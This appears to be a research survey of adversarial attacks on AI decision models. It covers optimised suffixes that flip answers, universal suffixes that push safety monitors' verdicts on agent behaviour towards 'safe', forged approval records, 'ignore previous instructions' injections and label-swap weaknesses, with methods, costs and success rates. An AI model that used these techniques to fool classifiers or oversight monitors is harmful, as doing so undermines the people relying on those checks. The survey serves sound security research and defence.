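Before running any search, *FlipJev* tested whether Jev simply obeys text inside a document. It asked Jev whether emails mention a machine-learning course, and added requests for the wrong answer, orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims that somebody had already checked the email, and a forged copy of Jev's own output. None of these flipped a correct decision in 10,240 paired tests. Five standard injections also failed on all 1,620 combinations of document and injection from 11 other datasets. These fixed texts clearly had little effect on Jev,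 although the email tests reuse the same messages so often that they amount to far fewer than 10,240 independent trials, and anybody could answer the question by reading the email.

The adaptive attack starts from a short seed text and edits it with a vocabulary of about 110 words, none of which name the subject of the question. For example, when the question is whether a news story is about sport, the suffix can't contain "team" or "league". In each round, the program makes 64 new suffixes from the best 16 by replacing, inserting, deleting and moving words, up to a limit of 32 tokens. The attack is fast because it doesn't need a second language model to write the text. Making 2,000 queries about an email took around two minutes and cost about ten US cents.

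The researchers ran one search for each of 180 documents from nine datasets. The right answer was always "yes", and Jev had given it a probability of at least 0.8. The search flipped Jev's answer for 58 documents (32 per cent) after a median of 1,380 queries, and 50 of those flips recurred in at least six of ten new queries. The number of flips was still rising when the budget ran out, so a longer search would probably have found more.

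In one of the email cases, Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.99. With a seven-token suffix, it gave "no" 0.77. The shift in the margin is

log(0.99 / 0.01) + log(0.77 / 0.23) = 4.60 + 1.21 ≈ 5.8 nats

The odds of "no" against "yes" rose by a factor of about 330. Because Jev rounds to two decimal places, the true shift in log-odds could be anywhere between 5.4 and 6.5 nats, or larger if 0.99 is the highest value Jev reports. The control theorems couldn't provide a number like this, but it comes from a successful search, and 17 of the 28 email searches found no flip.

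To find the universal suffixes, the program scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents. The resulting suffixes, one per dataset, flipped 114 of 264 unseen documents (43 per cent). The success rate ranged from 10 per cent on both news stories and scientific abstracts to 67 per cent on patents. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, the universal suffix flipped 63 per cent of the unseen documents, while separate searches had flipped only 5 per cent of their targets.

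The larger size of the universal search may explain why a shared suffix beat one tailored to the document. The universal search could test up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or 50,000 queries, while the search for a single document could use only 2,000. Averaging over ten documents also removes much of the random variation. The attacker runs the universal search once and needs no queries to attack the next document.

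### Why the suffixes work and where they transfer

Most of the suffixes that *FlipJev* lists look like fragments of a second question about the negative answer rather than orders. The researchers considered whether Jev might treat the suffix as an instruction or a claimed answer and comply with it, or might react to a pattern of particular words regardless of their meaning. To find out, they altered the suffixes and retested them on the unseen documents.

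In this second round, the original suffixes flipped 46 per cent of the documents. Replacing the negative word with its opposite reduced this to 3 per cent, and deleting the word "question" reduced it to 4 per cent. Suffixes with the words shuffled, or with only the negative word left, flipped none. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on particular words in a particular order.

The flip rates probably make the suffixes look more fragile than they are. The search stopped once the average probability of "no" on the training documents passed 0.5 and stayed above it on repeated queries. Many attacked documents therefore ended up near the threshold, and the average probability on unseen documents was between 0.36 and 0.55 in every dataset. A change that weakens a suffix by only a quarter of a nat can lower a document's probability from 0.53 to 0.47 and undo the flip. So a flip rate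 of zero may mean the suffix has lost all of its effect or only a little.

Another test gives better evidence for the word-pattern explanation. The researchers added a warning to the developer's question that told Jev to treat the document as untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. If the suffixes worked as instructions, this should have weakened them, but flips rose from 122 to 155 of the 264 documents. The warning cut flips from 42 to 7 on four datasets, but on the other five almost every document flipped. The suffixes for those five all kept the form of a question about the negative answer, and the warning happened to share some of their words. When the researchers deleted "question" from three of these suffixes, the flips disappeared without the warning but mostly remained with it. The warning seems to have supplied the missing part of the pattern.

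A suffix's effect can also depend on the form of the developer's question. On the same five datasets, the suffixes that flipped the yes-no answer left the equivalent multiple-choice answer correct on all 150 documents. A search aimed at the multiple-choice answer found different suffixes for DBpedia and the patents, and these flipped 22 of 60 multiple-choice answers but only 2 of 60 yes-no answers. On a dataset of very short texts, however, a suffix optimised against the multiple-choice form worked on both forms, flipping 83 per cent of the multiple-choice answers and 80 per cent of the yes-no answers.

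The researchers also applied each dataset's suffix to the other eight datasets, which cover different subjects. The flip rate averaged 18 per cent over the 72 combinations and was at least 50 per cent in 11 of them. A suffix found on full-length computer science papers flipped 90 to 100 per cent of the documents in five other datasets, but only half of the unseen papers in its own. Length may explain part of this difference. The papers average 2,831 tokens and the documents in those five datasets average between 50 and 283, so the suffix makes up a much larger share of the shorter texts.

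These tasks differ in subject, but they all ask a yes-no question whose right answer is "yes". The transfer is therefore consistent with the suffixes pushing the model towards "no" by a nearly constant amount. The suffixes might instead damage the model's judgement, and ruling that out would require also testing them on documents whose right answer is "no". An attacker could use a constant push towards "no" against a filter that asks whether a message is abusive. *FlipJev* also reports universal suffixes that moved verdicts on unsafe agent behaviour towards "safe".

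### Forcing every wrong answer

Birur and colleagues let the attacker write much more openly, even naming the target answer in the appended text. The text combines up to four components: a false boundary that seems to end the document, a claim of authority, an assertion that the target is correct, and an instruction to choose it. A language model writes several versions of each component to suit the record. The search adds components one at a time, keeps the five best combinations, and later removes components that don't help.

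The study's 240 records and 990 targets come from 16 tasks, which include routing complaints, classifying contract clauses and judging whether a password found in code is real. The success rates on initially correct decisions were:

- 31.6 per cent for Jev 1.14 and 36.6 for Jev 1.13
- 57.3 per cent for strands-2B, 69.1 for Clef and 78.9 for decider-4b
- 88.2 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, through OpenAI's Decisions API
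- 99.4 per cent for GLiNER2.5, a small encoder

A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and the attacks on all seven models cost 32.27 US dollars in total. GLiNER2.5 got only 65 per cent of the records right to begin with, so its result says little about more capable systems. Among the others, accuracy is a poor guide. Clef and GPT-6 Luna answered 95.4 and 95.0 per cent of the records correctly, but the attack succeeded 19 points more often on Luna. (It succeeded less often on Luna through an ordinary chat interface, though still most of the time when the model didn't reason first.)

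A wide margin also protects some models more than others. On Jev, the success rate fell from 62 per cent in the quarter of decisions with the narrowest margins to 21 per cent in the quarter with the widest. On GPT-6 Luna, it stayed between 84 and 92 per cent in all four quarters.

An attacker who can force any wrong answer, not just one, effectively makes the decision. Birur and colleagues therefore measure full control, the share of initially correct records on which attacks can force every wrong answer, with a separate attack for each. Full control was 20.2 per cent for Jev 1.14, 21.9 for Jev 1.13, 77.2 for GPT-6 Luna and 98.1 for GLiNER2.5.

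Full control gets harder as the number of options grows, because every attack has to succeed. If each wrong answer fell independently with probability p, the chance of full control over k wrong answers would be

P(full control) = pᵏ

At Jev 1.14's overall success rate of 0.316, this gives 32 per cent for one wrong answer and 0.3 per cent for five. At GPT-6 Luna's rate of 0.882, it gives 88 per cent for one and 53 per cent for five. The observed figures roughly match these. Among records with at least five wrong answers, the attack had full control over 2 of 105 records for Jev 1.14, 1 of 105 for Jev 1.13 and 66 of 103 for Luna.

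The formula is still too simple because it treats the attack's successes on different wrong answers for the same record as independent, when some records are easy to attack whatever the target. The tasks also differ in more than the number of options. Having more options therefore doesn't necessarily make a decision harder to control. On Jev 1.14, full control rose from 8 of 30 records with one wrong answer to 21 of 44 with two, and on GLiNER2.5 the attack controlled all 93 records with five or more wrong answers.

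Upgrading a model may not help much either. Of 981 targets that both versions of Jev initially resisted, the search succeeded on 107 only against version 1.13 and on 57 only against version 1.14. Some of these differences would probably appear in two searches of the same version, since the program writes its text partly at random, but the newer version still failed on some targets that the older one withstood.

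### Ordinary sentences and bad arguments

A person would notice most of the *JevBreak* suffixes because they state the answer. Xu and colleagues looked for additions that a reader would not notice. A language model writes up to four sentences of background, one at a time, and is not allowed to tell the decision model what to choose. A separate call to the same language model rejects sentences that read oddly or change the right answer. The search then extends the additions that moved the target most, using at most 64 queries per decision.

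In one example, a question about climate ethics, Jev initially gave the right option 0.97. After the program added a sentence about consequences for later generations, Jev gave the target option 0.54. Across seven datasets, the attack redirected 61.4 per cent of Jev's correct decisions and 64.9 to 73.2 per cent of those made by three other systems.

Most of this success comes from trying many sentences. A single neutral sentence caused Jev to choose the targeted wrong answer in 2.2 per cent of decisions, and a single sentence written with the target in mind did so in 16.9 per cent. Independent attempts under the same limit of 64 queries raised the rate to 48.0 per cent, and building on earlier attempts added another 13.4 points.

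The attack succeeded less often when Jev started with high confidence in the right answer. It worked on 45.5 per cent of the decisions in which that confidence was 0.9 or above, and on about 83 per cent of the rest, a rate calculated from the published counts.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve kinds of edit on 862 questions. Overall, the attacks flipped 46.3 per cent of Jev's correct decisions, while repeating the original requests produced wrong answers only 0.17 per cent of the time. The rate varied widely by type of edit. Reordering the options flipped 2.4 per cent of decisions, paraphrasing a sentence 8.0 per cent and substituting synonyms 9.1 per cent. A flawed argument for a wrong answer, with no command, flipped 77.2 per cent, and an adaptive command flipped 92.0 per cent.

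In one of the questions, a customer asks how many virtual cards they can create in a day. A complete answer would state a limit. The attacker's text argues that the number of cards depends on the money in the account, so the answer must be the account balance. Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97. A careful reader would spot the bad reasoning, but a filter that looks for commands would not block the text because it contains none.

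On a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, the full search again flipped far more decisions than the first proposal, 43.2 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent. The researchers then tried the edits found against Jev on eight open models, without further search, and flipped 34.0 to 51.7 per cent of those models' correct decisions. These models produce their probabilities through several different readouts, so the edits don't depend on a particular one.

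The researchers took 586 of the 862 reference answers from Jev's own stable responses. Three language models that labelled the questions without seeing Jev's answers agreed with 98.8 per cent of those 586. Most of the flips are therefore probably real changes from right to wrong, but Jev's clean accuracy of 92.9 per cent on this benchmark partly reflects its agreement with itself.

### Why success rates run from a few per cent to nearly all

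*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports the lowest attack success rates. Wu and Lim tested 510 cases in which an AI agent has received a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, and Jev chooses the next action from three options. The attacker writes part of that output to make Jev choose a particular harmful tool. The original attack text succeeded in 9 cases. A search over 72 templates, with 24 attempts per case, raised this to 18, or 3.5 per cent.

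| Experiment | What the attacker may change | Query budget | Target | Success on Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | Part of one tool output, from templates | 24 attempts | A harmful tool, 510 cases | 3.5% |
| *FlipJev*, separate suffixes | Up to 32 tokens at the end, no words about the subject | 2,000 | "No" instead of "yes", 180 documents | 32% |
| Birur and colleagues | Text at the end of one field, may name the answer | 256 | Every wrong option, 983 targets | 36.6% |
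| *FlipJev*, universal suffixes | As above | 5,000 candidates on training documents, none on new ones | "No" instead of "yes", 264 documents | 43% |
| Hu and colleagues | Wording, arguments, commands or options | 64 to 1,024 | Any wrong answer, 862 questions | 46.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Up to four natural sentences | 64 | Most probable wrong option, 508 decisions | 61.4% |

The choice of target explains a good deal of the difference between these experiments' results. Xu and colleagues always targeted the wrong option to which Jev already gave the highest probability, which left the smallest margin to overcome. Birur and colleagues targeted every wrong option, including implausible ones. Wu and Lim targeted actions that had little to do with what the user wanted.

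Xu and colleagues redirected 85.7 per cent of Jev's correct choices in their tool-choice test, while Wu and Lim redirected 3.5 per cent in theirs. Xu and colleagues added sentences to the user's last message, where a request for a different action would normally carry weight. Wu and Lim added theirs to a tool's output, where an outsider would more often be able to write.

The initial gap again mattered in Wu and Lim's cases. All 13 attacks succeeded when the safe action led by no more than 0.1 in probability or was already behind. When the lead was larger, 4 of 29 attacks succeeded if the attacker's text made up most of the tool output, and 1 of 468 succeeded if it was embedded in longer output. Of the 18 successes, 14 had the same goal, an emergency dispatch, so the results depend heavily on one type of attack.

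Their search was also fairly weak. It had few templates and kept a change only if the target's reported probability rose by at least 0.01. It found no such change in 40 per cent of cases, though some of the texts it tried in those cases may have raised the probability by too little to show after Jev's rounding. The 3.5 per cent fairly measures how well these templates work, but not how safe Jev is in the role.

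The same experiment can give very different success rates depending on whether they are averaged over all attempts or count every item on which at least one attempt succeeded. Birur and colleagues first tried nine fixed templates. On Jev 1.13, a template reached its chosen target 7.5 per cent of the time on average, but for about 47 per cent of the initially correct records, at least one template aimed at a wrong answer succeeded. Hu and colleagues' overall rate of 46.3 per cent is also an average over methods. For 91.5 per cent of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one method flipped the answer. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) makes the same distinction between an attacker who uses one fixed string and one who tries many on each item and keeps the best.

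### Commands and claims

The experiments seem to conflict on whether decision models obey injected instructions. *FlipJev* reports no flips from fixed commands. Wu and Lim found that an order to ignore previous instructions weakened their attack. The target's average probability fell by 0.032, and none of the 510 cases succeeded. But Hu and colleagues flipped 92 per cent of decisions with what they call a command.

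Birur and colleagues compared a bare command with a similar command accompanied by a false record that the decision had already been approved. Adding the record raised the attack's success rate from 1.2 to 68.2 per cent on GPT-6 Luna and by 16.7 percentage points on Jev 1.13. In the adaptive attacks, about half of the successful suffixes for these two models contained no instruction. A test consisting only of orders to ignore the rules would have made both models look nearly immune.

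Their explanation is that decision models must read records containing genuine reviews and earlier decisions, which should affect the answer. Training a model to distrust orders in such a record doesn't teach it to doubt a claim that someone has already made the decision. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

This makes Hu and colleagues' result less surprising. In their worked example, the "command" is worded as a clarification of the task and includes a statement that the criteria have changed, so it is at least partly a claim. Their program also rewrote its text in response to Jev's answers, and first proposals in this family of attacks succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

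Claims don't always work, however. The fixed texts in the *FlipJev* email tests included a false statement that someone had checked the answer, but it didn't flip any answers. This is probably because the email plainly shows whether it mentions a course, so a false claim has to contradict it. In Birur and colleagues' tests, attacks on Jev also succeeded only 3 to 9 per cent of the time on two complaint tasks and one contract task whose answers follow from the text. When the task was to say which file a software fix had changed, attacks succeeded 83 to 100 per cent of the time on every model. The record in that task leaves several answers open, so a claim can decide between them without contradicting anything.

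The optimised suffixes in *FlipJev* flip answers that are plain from the document, without using a command or a believable claim. Finding one typically takes over a thousand queries for a single document, compared with a few dozen for a persuasive false record.

### Whether the right answer stays the same

Some of these flips might not be errors, because an addition can supply facts that change the right answer. Searching for additions makes this more likely, because the program selects whatever moves the probabilities, and the surest way to move them is to supply real evidence for another option.

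Hu and colleagues had language models review every edit. The review removed 2,216 of 7,802 edits, including more than half of those that added supposedly irrelevant background. It lowered the apparent share of decisions flipped by adding deceptively similar options from 38.4 to 8.3 per cent, but lowered the share flipped by flawed arguments only from 79.6 to 77.2 per cent. If every removed edit counts as a failed attack, the overall success rate drops from 46.3 to 32.3 per cent.

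The reviewers were not very reliable. Another language model had labelled 52 edits case by case, and the first review agreed with those labels 75 per cent of the time and the stricter review 74 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for the first review and 0.41 for the stricter one. But even if a quarter of the surviving flawed-argument flips were legitimate changes of answer, that attack would still have succeeded on about 58 per cent of decisions. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

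Xu and colleagues had three annotators judge 250 successful additions mixed with 100 unsuccessful ones, without telling them which were which or what the model had answered. A majority of annotators judged 91.6 per cent of the successful additions and 93.0 per cent of the unsuccessful ones to be natural and free of anything that changed the right answer. If the attack had worked mainly by changing the right answer, the successful additions should have passed noticeably less often. Removing 8.4 per cent of the flips, the share of successful additions that failed this check, would lower Jev's rate from 61.4 to about 56 per cent.

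On 45.1 per cent of Jev's initially correct decisions, the attack raised the probability of a wrong option to 0.7 or more, even though another option remained clearly better. A sentence designed to make a wrong option more plausible should arguably raise its probability somewhat, but that would justify only a small shift near an even split.

Birur and colleagues assume that a human reader would still give the original answer. This is convincing when the added text contradicts a complaint or a contract clause. It is less convincing for the task about software fixes, where naming a plausible file in a bug report looks like a useful contribution, and for a similar task about version numbers. These two tasks account for only 90 of the 990 targets, though. Leaving them out would reduce the success rate on Jev 1.13 from 36.6 per cent to between 30 and 32 per cent.

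The objection is weakest against *FlipJev*. The researchers barred words about the subject from the suffix, so it can't add relevant facts, and they left film reviews out of their totals because added words can change a review's sentiment. An email that mentions a machine-learning course still mentions it after seven unrelated tokens are added, so Jev is wrong when it answers "no".

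## Experiments that separate the model from the scoring procedure

A successful attack on option scoring doesn't show whether the weakness comes from the model or the scoring procedure. To tell which, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. If the scoring procedure is the cause, changing the readout or prompt layout should remove the weakness, even with the same model weights. If the model is the cause, the weakness should persist across readouts, and its size should vary between models that share a readout.

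The meaningless greetings that Cho and colleagues used as answer options clearly exploited the scoring procedure, since they stopped working when the scoring rule changed. Other weaknesses are harder to attribute because the model and the scoring procedure can both be partly responsible. For example, a model may have learned to follow a misleading cue, while the prompt layout determines whether that cue reaches it.

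### When a label contradicts its definition

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether a model follows an option's label or its definition when the two disagree. In one question, about whether a person should review an AI agent's log, they first defined "yes" as meaning that somebody should inspect the log and "no" as meaning that nobody needs to. They then swapped the two labels and left the rest of the request alone. A model that follows the definitions should return the other label after the swap, while one that follows the labels returns the same label and so chooses the opposite definition.

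On 1,200 questions about invoices, agent logs, security alerts and customer service, LAYA chose a different definition 76.9 per cent of the time after the labels "yes" and "no" were swapped. With the labels 0 and 1, the figure was only 6.5 per cent. Random five-character strings had about as little effect as 0 and 1, so the changes come from the ordinary meanings of "yes" and "no". Jev changed 32.5 per cent of its decisions with "yes" and "no" and 2.1 per cent with 0 and 1. The 2.1 per cent is only slightly higher than its rate of change between identical requests.

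Sun and colleagues also measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The swap lowered LAYA's AUC from 93.8 to 23.2 per cent, so LAYA could still tell the cases apart but mostly ranked them in the wrong order. A constant push towards one answer wouldn't reverse the ranking, and changing the threshold wouldn't correct it. Jev's AUC fell from 81.5 to 58.1 per cent, which looks more like a loss of the ability to tell the cases apart than a reversal.

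When there are more options, labels alone can determine which one a model chooses. One question asks which number a short program stores, and each option has a number as its label and a definition that states the result. LAYA gave the correct answer, 0, a probability of 50.4 per cent. The researchers then moved every label to a neighbouring definition, which put the label "0" on the definition that gives the result as −17. LAYA then gave that option the highest probability, 41.2 per cent.

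An earlier version of the paper named the constrained decision head in its title. The current version makes the weaker suggestion that how a head reads an option affects how much the label counts. LAYA reads one marker per option, while Open-Jev averages over the whole option, so a one-word label is a small part of what it reads. Swapping "yes" and "no" changed only 19.5 per cent of Open-Jev's decisions.

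Two of Sun and colleagues' other results fit this suggestion badly. "False" and "true" are just as short, yet swapping them changed 47.8 per cent of Open-Jev's decisions, almost as many as LAYA's 49.7 per cent. Swapping A and B, which have no relevant meaning, changed 26.0 per cent of Open-Jev's decisions but only 6.0 per cent of LAYA's. Open-Jev's accuracy before any swap, averaged over the two answers, was also only about 60 per cent, little better than guessing. A model whose answers often don't depend on the case may keep the same answer for reasons unrelated to its readout.

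### Taking the label out of the prompt

Azizi and colleagues tested the decision-head explanation on open models, whose code they could change. They began by measuring how much labels and definitions each contribute. The 833 questions came from ordinary classification tasks, such as judging film reviews. These are the accuracies of VON and of the LAYA version trained for typed decisions:

| What the request contains | LAYA | VON |
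|---|---|---|
| Class names and definitions | 0.8487 | 0.8511 |
| Class names only | 0.8559 | 0.5102 |
| Letters and definitions | 0.7971 | 0.8511 |
| Letters only | 0.5690 | 0.5102 |
| Class names on the wrong definitions | 0.1357 | 0.8511 |

Deleting every definition made no real difference to LAYA. The result with letters shows that it could use the definitions, but it hardly used them when it had a meaningful label. When the label and the definition conflicted, it nearly always followed the label.

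Relying on the label is sensible if the label already names the right class, as "positive" does for a film review. Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, a set of synthetic support tickets for which relying on the label doesn't work. Its rules, such as escalating a ticket when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund, appear only in the definitions. LAYA's accuracy was 0.742 when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 0.893 when they were called A and B.

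The meaningful labels seem to have made LAYA rely less on the tickets. With those labels, its answer matched the one it gave to an empty ticket 63.4 per cent of the time. With letters, this fell to 52.4 per cent. A perfect model would score 50, since each answer was correct for half the tickets. But the direction of a label's influence depends on the model. Swapping "escalate" and "hold" between their definitions raised this LAYA version's accuracy to 0.836 and lowered another version's from 0.791 to 0.530.

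Azizi and colleagues took the labels out of LAYA's input and added them to VON's, which normally leaves them out. They changed one expression in each program and left the weights and decision heads unchanged. Without the labels, all three LAYA versions gave the same answers whatever the options were called. The typed-decisions version scored 0.891 on PolicyBench and 0.807 on the classification tasks. With the labels added, VON scored 0.857 on the classification tasks when the labels were correct, but 0.228 when they contradicted the definitions.

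LAYA's new stability was inevitable, because requests that had differed only in their labels were now identical. The result for VON is more informative because its usual input contains no labels. Its head presumably had no chance to learn to rely on them, yet it followed wrong labels as soon as they appeared. The weights apparently already favored a short, familiar name over a longer definition, but the usual layout kept that preference from having any effect.

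Ordinary language models show the same preference as VON and LAYA, although they have no decision head and do not build on ModernBERT, the encoder that VON and LAYA share. The effect therefore requires neither a decision head nor ModernBERT. When Azizi and colleagues scored the option strings with Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the meaningful labels with letters raised its accuracy on PolicyBench from 0.789 to 0.909. The same change raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 0.723 to 0.877. On the classification tasks, contradictory labels lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 for Mistral.

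Nobody outside TypeSafe can patch Jev in this way. But the labels must reach Jev's input in some form, because swapping them changed a third of its decisions.

Changing the layout works against misleading labels because the model can do its task without them, although LAYA scored four points lower without labels on the classification tasks, where they are useful. A developer can't remove the judged text, which is where most outside attackers write, so the layout experiment provides little evidence about whether a better prompt could stop attacks on that text.

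Software that acts on these decisions may not detect the errors. With ordinary labels, LAYA's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.81. When the labels contradicted the definitions, the AUC fell to 0.24, meaning LAYA tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A threshold that sends uncertain cases to a person would then pass many of the errors and send the correct answers for review.

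### A weakness that a new layout doesn't remove

Azizi and colleagues also negated yes-no questions by asking whether the statement was false. This reverses the right answer, so the probability of "yes" should change accordingly, but in the typed decision models it barely changed. LAYA's accuracy fell from 0.642 to 0.358 and VON's from 0.738 to 0.263. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 1, as it would if a model gave the same answers to both forms of the question.

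VON's immunity to labels did not protect it here, and an explicit instruction to pay attention to the negation did not help LAYA either. Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored through its option strings, fell from 0.692 to 0.278. The weakness persisted across two prompt layouts and two kinds of readout, as expected if it comes from the model rather than the scoring procedure. But the largest ordinary language model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable one might handle negations correctly with the same readout.

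### The same weights with different readouts

A readout can also be changed directly. Azizi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the PolicyBench tickets and obtained its decisions in three ways:

| Readout | Meaningful labels | A and B | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.789 | 0.909 | 0.835 |
| First-token score | 0.800 | 0.907 | 0.832 |
| Written answer | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.793 |

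The two scoring rules agree closely, so length normalisation isn't responsible for the label effect. Having Qwen write its answer instead of scoring the options made it more accurate and reduced the benefit of neutral labels from about 11 or 12 points to 2. However, misleading labels lowered accuracy by 14 points when Qwen wrote its answer, but raised it slightly when the options were scored. Qwen therefore depends on the labels with either method, though the method changes how they affect its decision.

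In an earlier version of PolicyBench, one option's definition said only that none of the other conditions applied. Misleading labels then reduced both scoring rules to chance (0.501), while written answers stayed at 0.849. This contrast disappeared once both options had equally specific definitions, so Azizi and colleagues don't claim that scoring causes the label effect.

Two older papers give stronger evidence against first-token scores. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them with the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote. The two often disagreed, and the scores depended more than the written answers on the prompt format and on a preference for particular letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared accuracy under the two methods on MMLU. Gemma 7B's accuracy was 30.2 per cent by first-token score and 50.8 per cent by written answer. The gap was 8.2 points for Llama 2 7B, 7.4 for Llama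 2 13B and 0.4 for Mistral 7B.

A chat model often begins its answer with a few introductory words. When it does, the program compares the probabilities of the four letters at a position where the model was about to write something else. This would explain a gap as large as Gemma's. Such a gap reflects a fault in the measurement more than in the model's knowledge.

Typed decision models can avoid this mismatch because their developers train them for the position that the program reads. Tang and Zheng cite a comparison of two Qwen3-4B models, one trained to write its answers and the other to supply a typed readout. The first reached an AUC of 0.950 when read through its label probabilities, and the second reached 0.972. A model trained to write answers can apparently still work well when read through its label probabilities, so the large gaps from 2024 don't show that today's scores misrepresent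 the models.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering can make its decisions worse. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) used models to predict whether shoppers would redeem coupons or react to changes in a shop's product range. Most of the models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B they had trained on customer behaviour. In one condition, the program read the probability of "yes" immediately. In the other, the model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before the program read that probability.

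In 12 of 13 comparisons, the immediate score ranked real outcomes more accurately than the score taken after a written explanation, by up to 14.5 AUC points. The exception was a model that had not been trained on customer behaviour. One of the 12 comparisons used GPT-5.5, for which token probabilities aren't available, so the researchers compared a number written before the explanation with one written after it. Kraisingkorn and colleagues found that the gap was larger where the most predictive fact about the customer dropped out of the explanation. In those cases, the final answer may not reflect that fact either.

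The experiment counts against treating written reasoning as the model's true judgement and the score as a poor imitation of it. It doesn't show that scoring resists attacks better, because none of these customers was trying to mislead the model.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took edits to the judged text that a program had optimised against Jev's multiple-choice questions, and reused them with yes-no questions about the same material. The edits, which changed spelling, words or sentence structure, succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time with the multiple-choice questions and 20.3 per cent with the yes-no questions. When edits optimised against the yes-no questions were reused with multiple choice, their success rate fell from 18.3 to 13.4 per cent.

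The attacks therefore kept more than two thirds of their success rate when the form of the question changed. The *FlipJev* suffixes often depended much more on the form, probably because they resembled fragments of a yes-no question, whereas a misspelling is the same in both forms. The effect of the decision format thus varies between attacks, even on a single model.

### GPT-6 Luna behind two interfaces

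Birur and colleagues ran the most direct test with a deliberate attacker. They attacked GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's Decisions API and its ordinary chat interface. In chat, Luna replied with an option letter, and the researchers varied how much reasoning it did first. They kept the records and targets the same throughout, and the attack program searched for new text in each setting.

| Interface | Attack success | Full control | Accuracy under attack |
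|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| Chat, no reasoning | 76.5% | 45.2% | 7.5% |
| Chat, low reasoning effort | 61.3% | 36.0% | 14.2% |
| Chat, high reasoning effort | 59.9% | 33.1% | 17.1% |

In chat, Luna wrote only one letter. The researchers sampled that letter nine times and took the majority. Apart from sampling error, this picks the letter with the highest probability, as a first-token readout does. The two settings may therefore differ less in their readout than in other ways, so the drop from 88.2 to 76.5 per cent may not be an effect of scoring.

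The Decisions API and the chat requests differ in several other ways. OpenAI adds a system prompt to the Decisions API that outsiders can't see, and may have calibrated the model for this service. The chat requests had no system prompt. They also described the options without giving their labels, but the attacker's text often referred to the target by its label, so in chat the attack could have been naming a label that Luna had never seen.

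The attacker also got less precise feedback in chat. Nine samples give probabilities in steps of one ninth, while the Decisions API gives them in steps of one hundredth, so the search may have missed edits that were helping. The only evidence that both services use the same weights is that they report the same model name. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the 11.7-point difference to any one of these features.

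On the targets that the researchers compared in both settings, 178 attacks worked only through the Decisions API and 70 worked only in chat, so neither interface was easier to attack on every target. When the researchers copied successful texts from the Decisions API into chat, 28.0 per cent reached their target there, compared with 76.5 per cent of texts developed in chat. Anyone who tested chat with only the copied texts would have overestimated its security.

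Varying the model's reasoning effort gives a cleaner comparison because the interface stays the same. Low effort reduced the attack's success rate by 15.2 points, and high effort reduced it by only another 1.4. This is evidence that answering without intermediate steps contributes to the weakness. But even at high effort, when the model no longer had to answer immediately, six in ten attacks succeeded, which is hard to explain by the scoring procedure alone.

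The text of the successful attacks suggests why reasoning helps only partly. An instruction to choose the target appeared in 52 per cent of them through the Decisions API, 32 per cent in chat without reasoning and 17 per cent in chat with reasoning. False statements about the right answer became more common with reasoning, appearing in 84 per cent of the successful texts. The success rate of a fixed text that imitated an earlier classifier's result also rose, from 36.1 to 44.8 per cent. Luna seems better at rejecting instructions when it reasons, but reasoning doesn't let it check whether an earlier decision took place.

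### Different models with the same readout

If the scoring procedure were the only source of weakness, models scored the same way should be about equally weak. Cho and colleagues found that choice sensitivity varied among Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but larger models were reliably less sensitive only in the cloze format. In the formats that list the options, sensitivity sometimes rose with size.

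The wording around the question also affects choice sensitivity. On HellaSwag, adding a sentence that described the task reduced choice sensitivity markedly, even though the weights and the scoring rule stayed the same. Adding such a sentence made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, held the readout constant across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks. They always took the most probable option letter at the first position, and rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter. A model that keeps choosing the same option then picks each letter equally often. Only questions on which its choice changes can make the letters uneven. This gives an exact equation:

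unevenness over all questions = share of questions with a changing choice × unevenness over those questions

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter. Suppose one model changes its choice on 40 per cent of questions, with an unevenness of 0.05 on those questions. Another changes its choice on 10 per cent, with an unevenness of 0.20. Both have an overall unevenness of 0.02, although the first is far less stable and the second favours certain letters much more strongly.

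The share of questions on which a model's choice changed with the order of the options had a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, because a model whose choice changes must be wrong in at least one order. With K options and accuracy A, the share therefore can't exceed K × (1 − A), which is 40 per cent for four options and 90 per cent accuracy. But the relationship also held where this limit was 100 per cent or more. Choices changed mostly on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities.

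In Ok and colleagues' experiments, dividing out a model's general preference for each letter spread its choices more evenly across the letters, but nearly as many choices still changed with the order of the options. A better readout can therefore partly correct a letter preference, while the instability seems to follow the model's own uncertainty. These experiments shuffled the options and had no attacker, though, and among the systems in *JevBreak*, high accuracy did not guarantee resistance to a targeted search.

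### Thirty decision models under the same attacks

Lan and colleagues tested 30 text configurations against the same attacks. They developed edits to the judged text by searching against Jev, then tried those edits on five other decision models. They also wrote instructions that named a wrong answer and added them to either the judged text or the developer's question.

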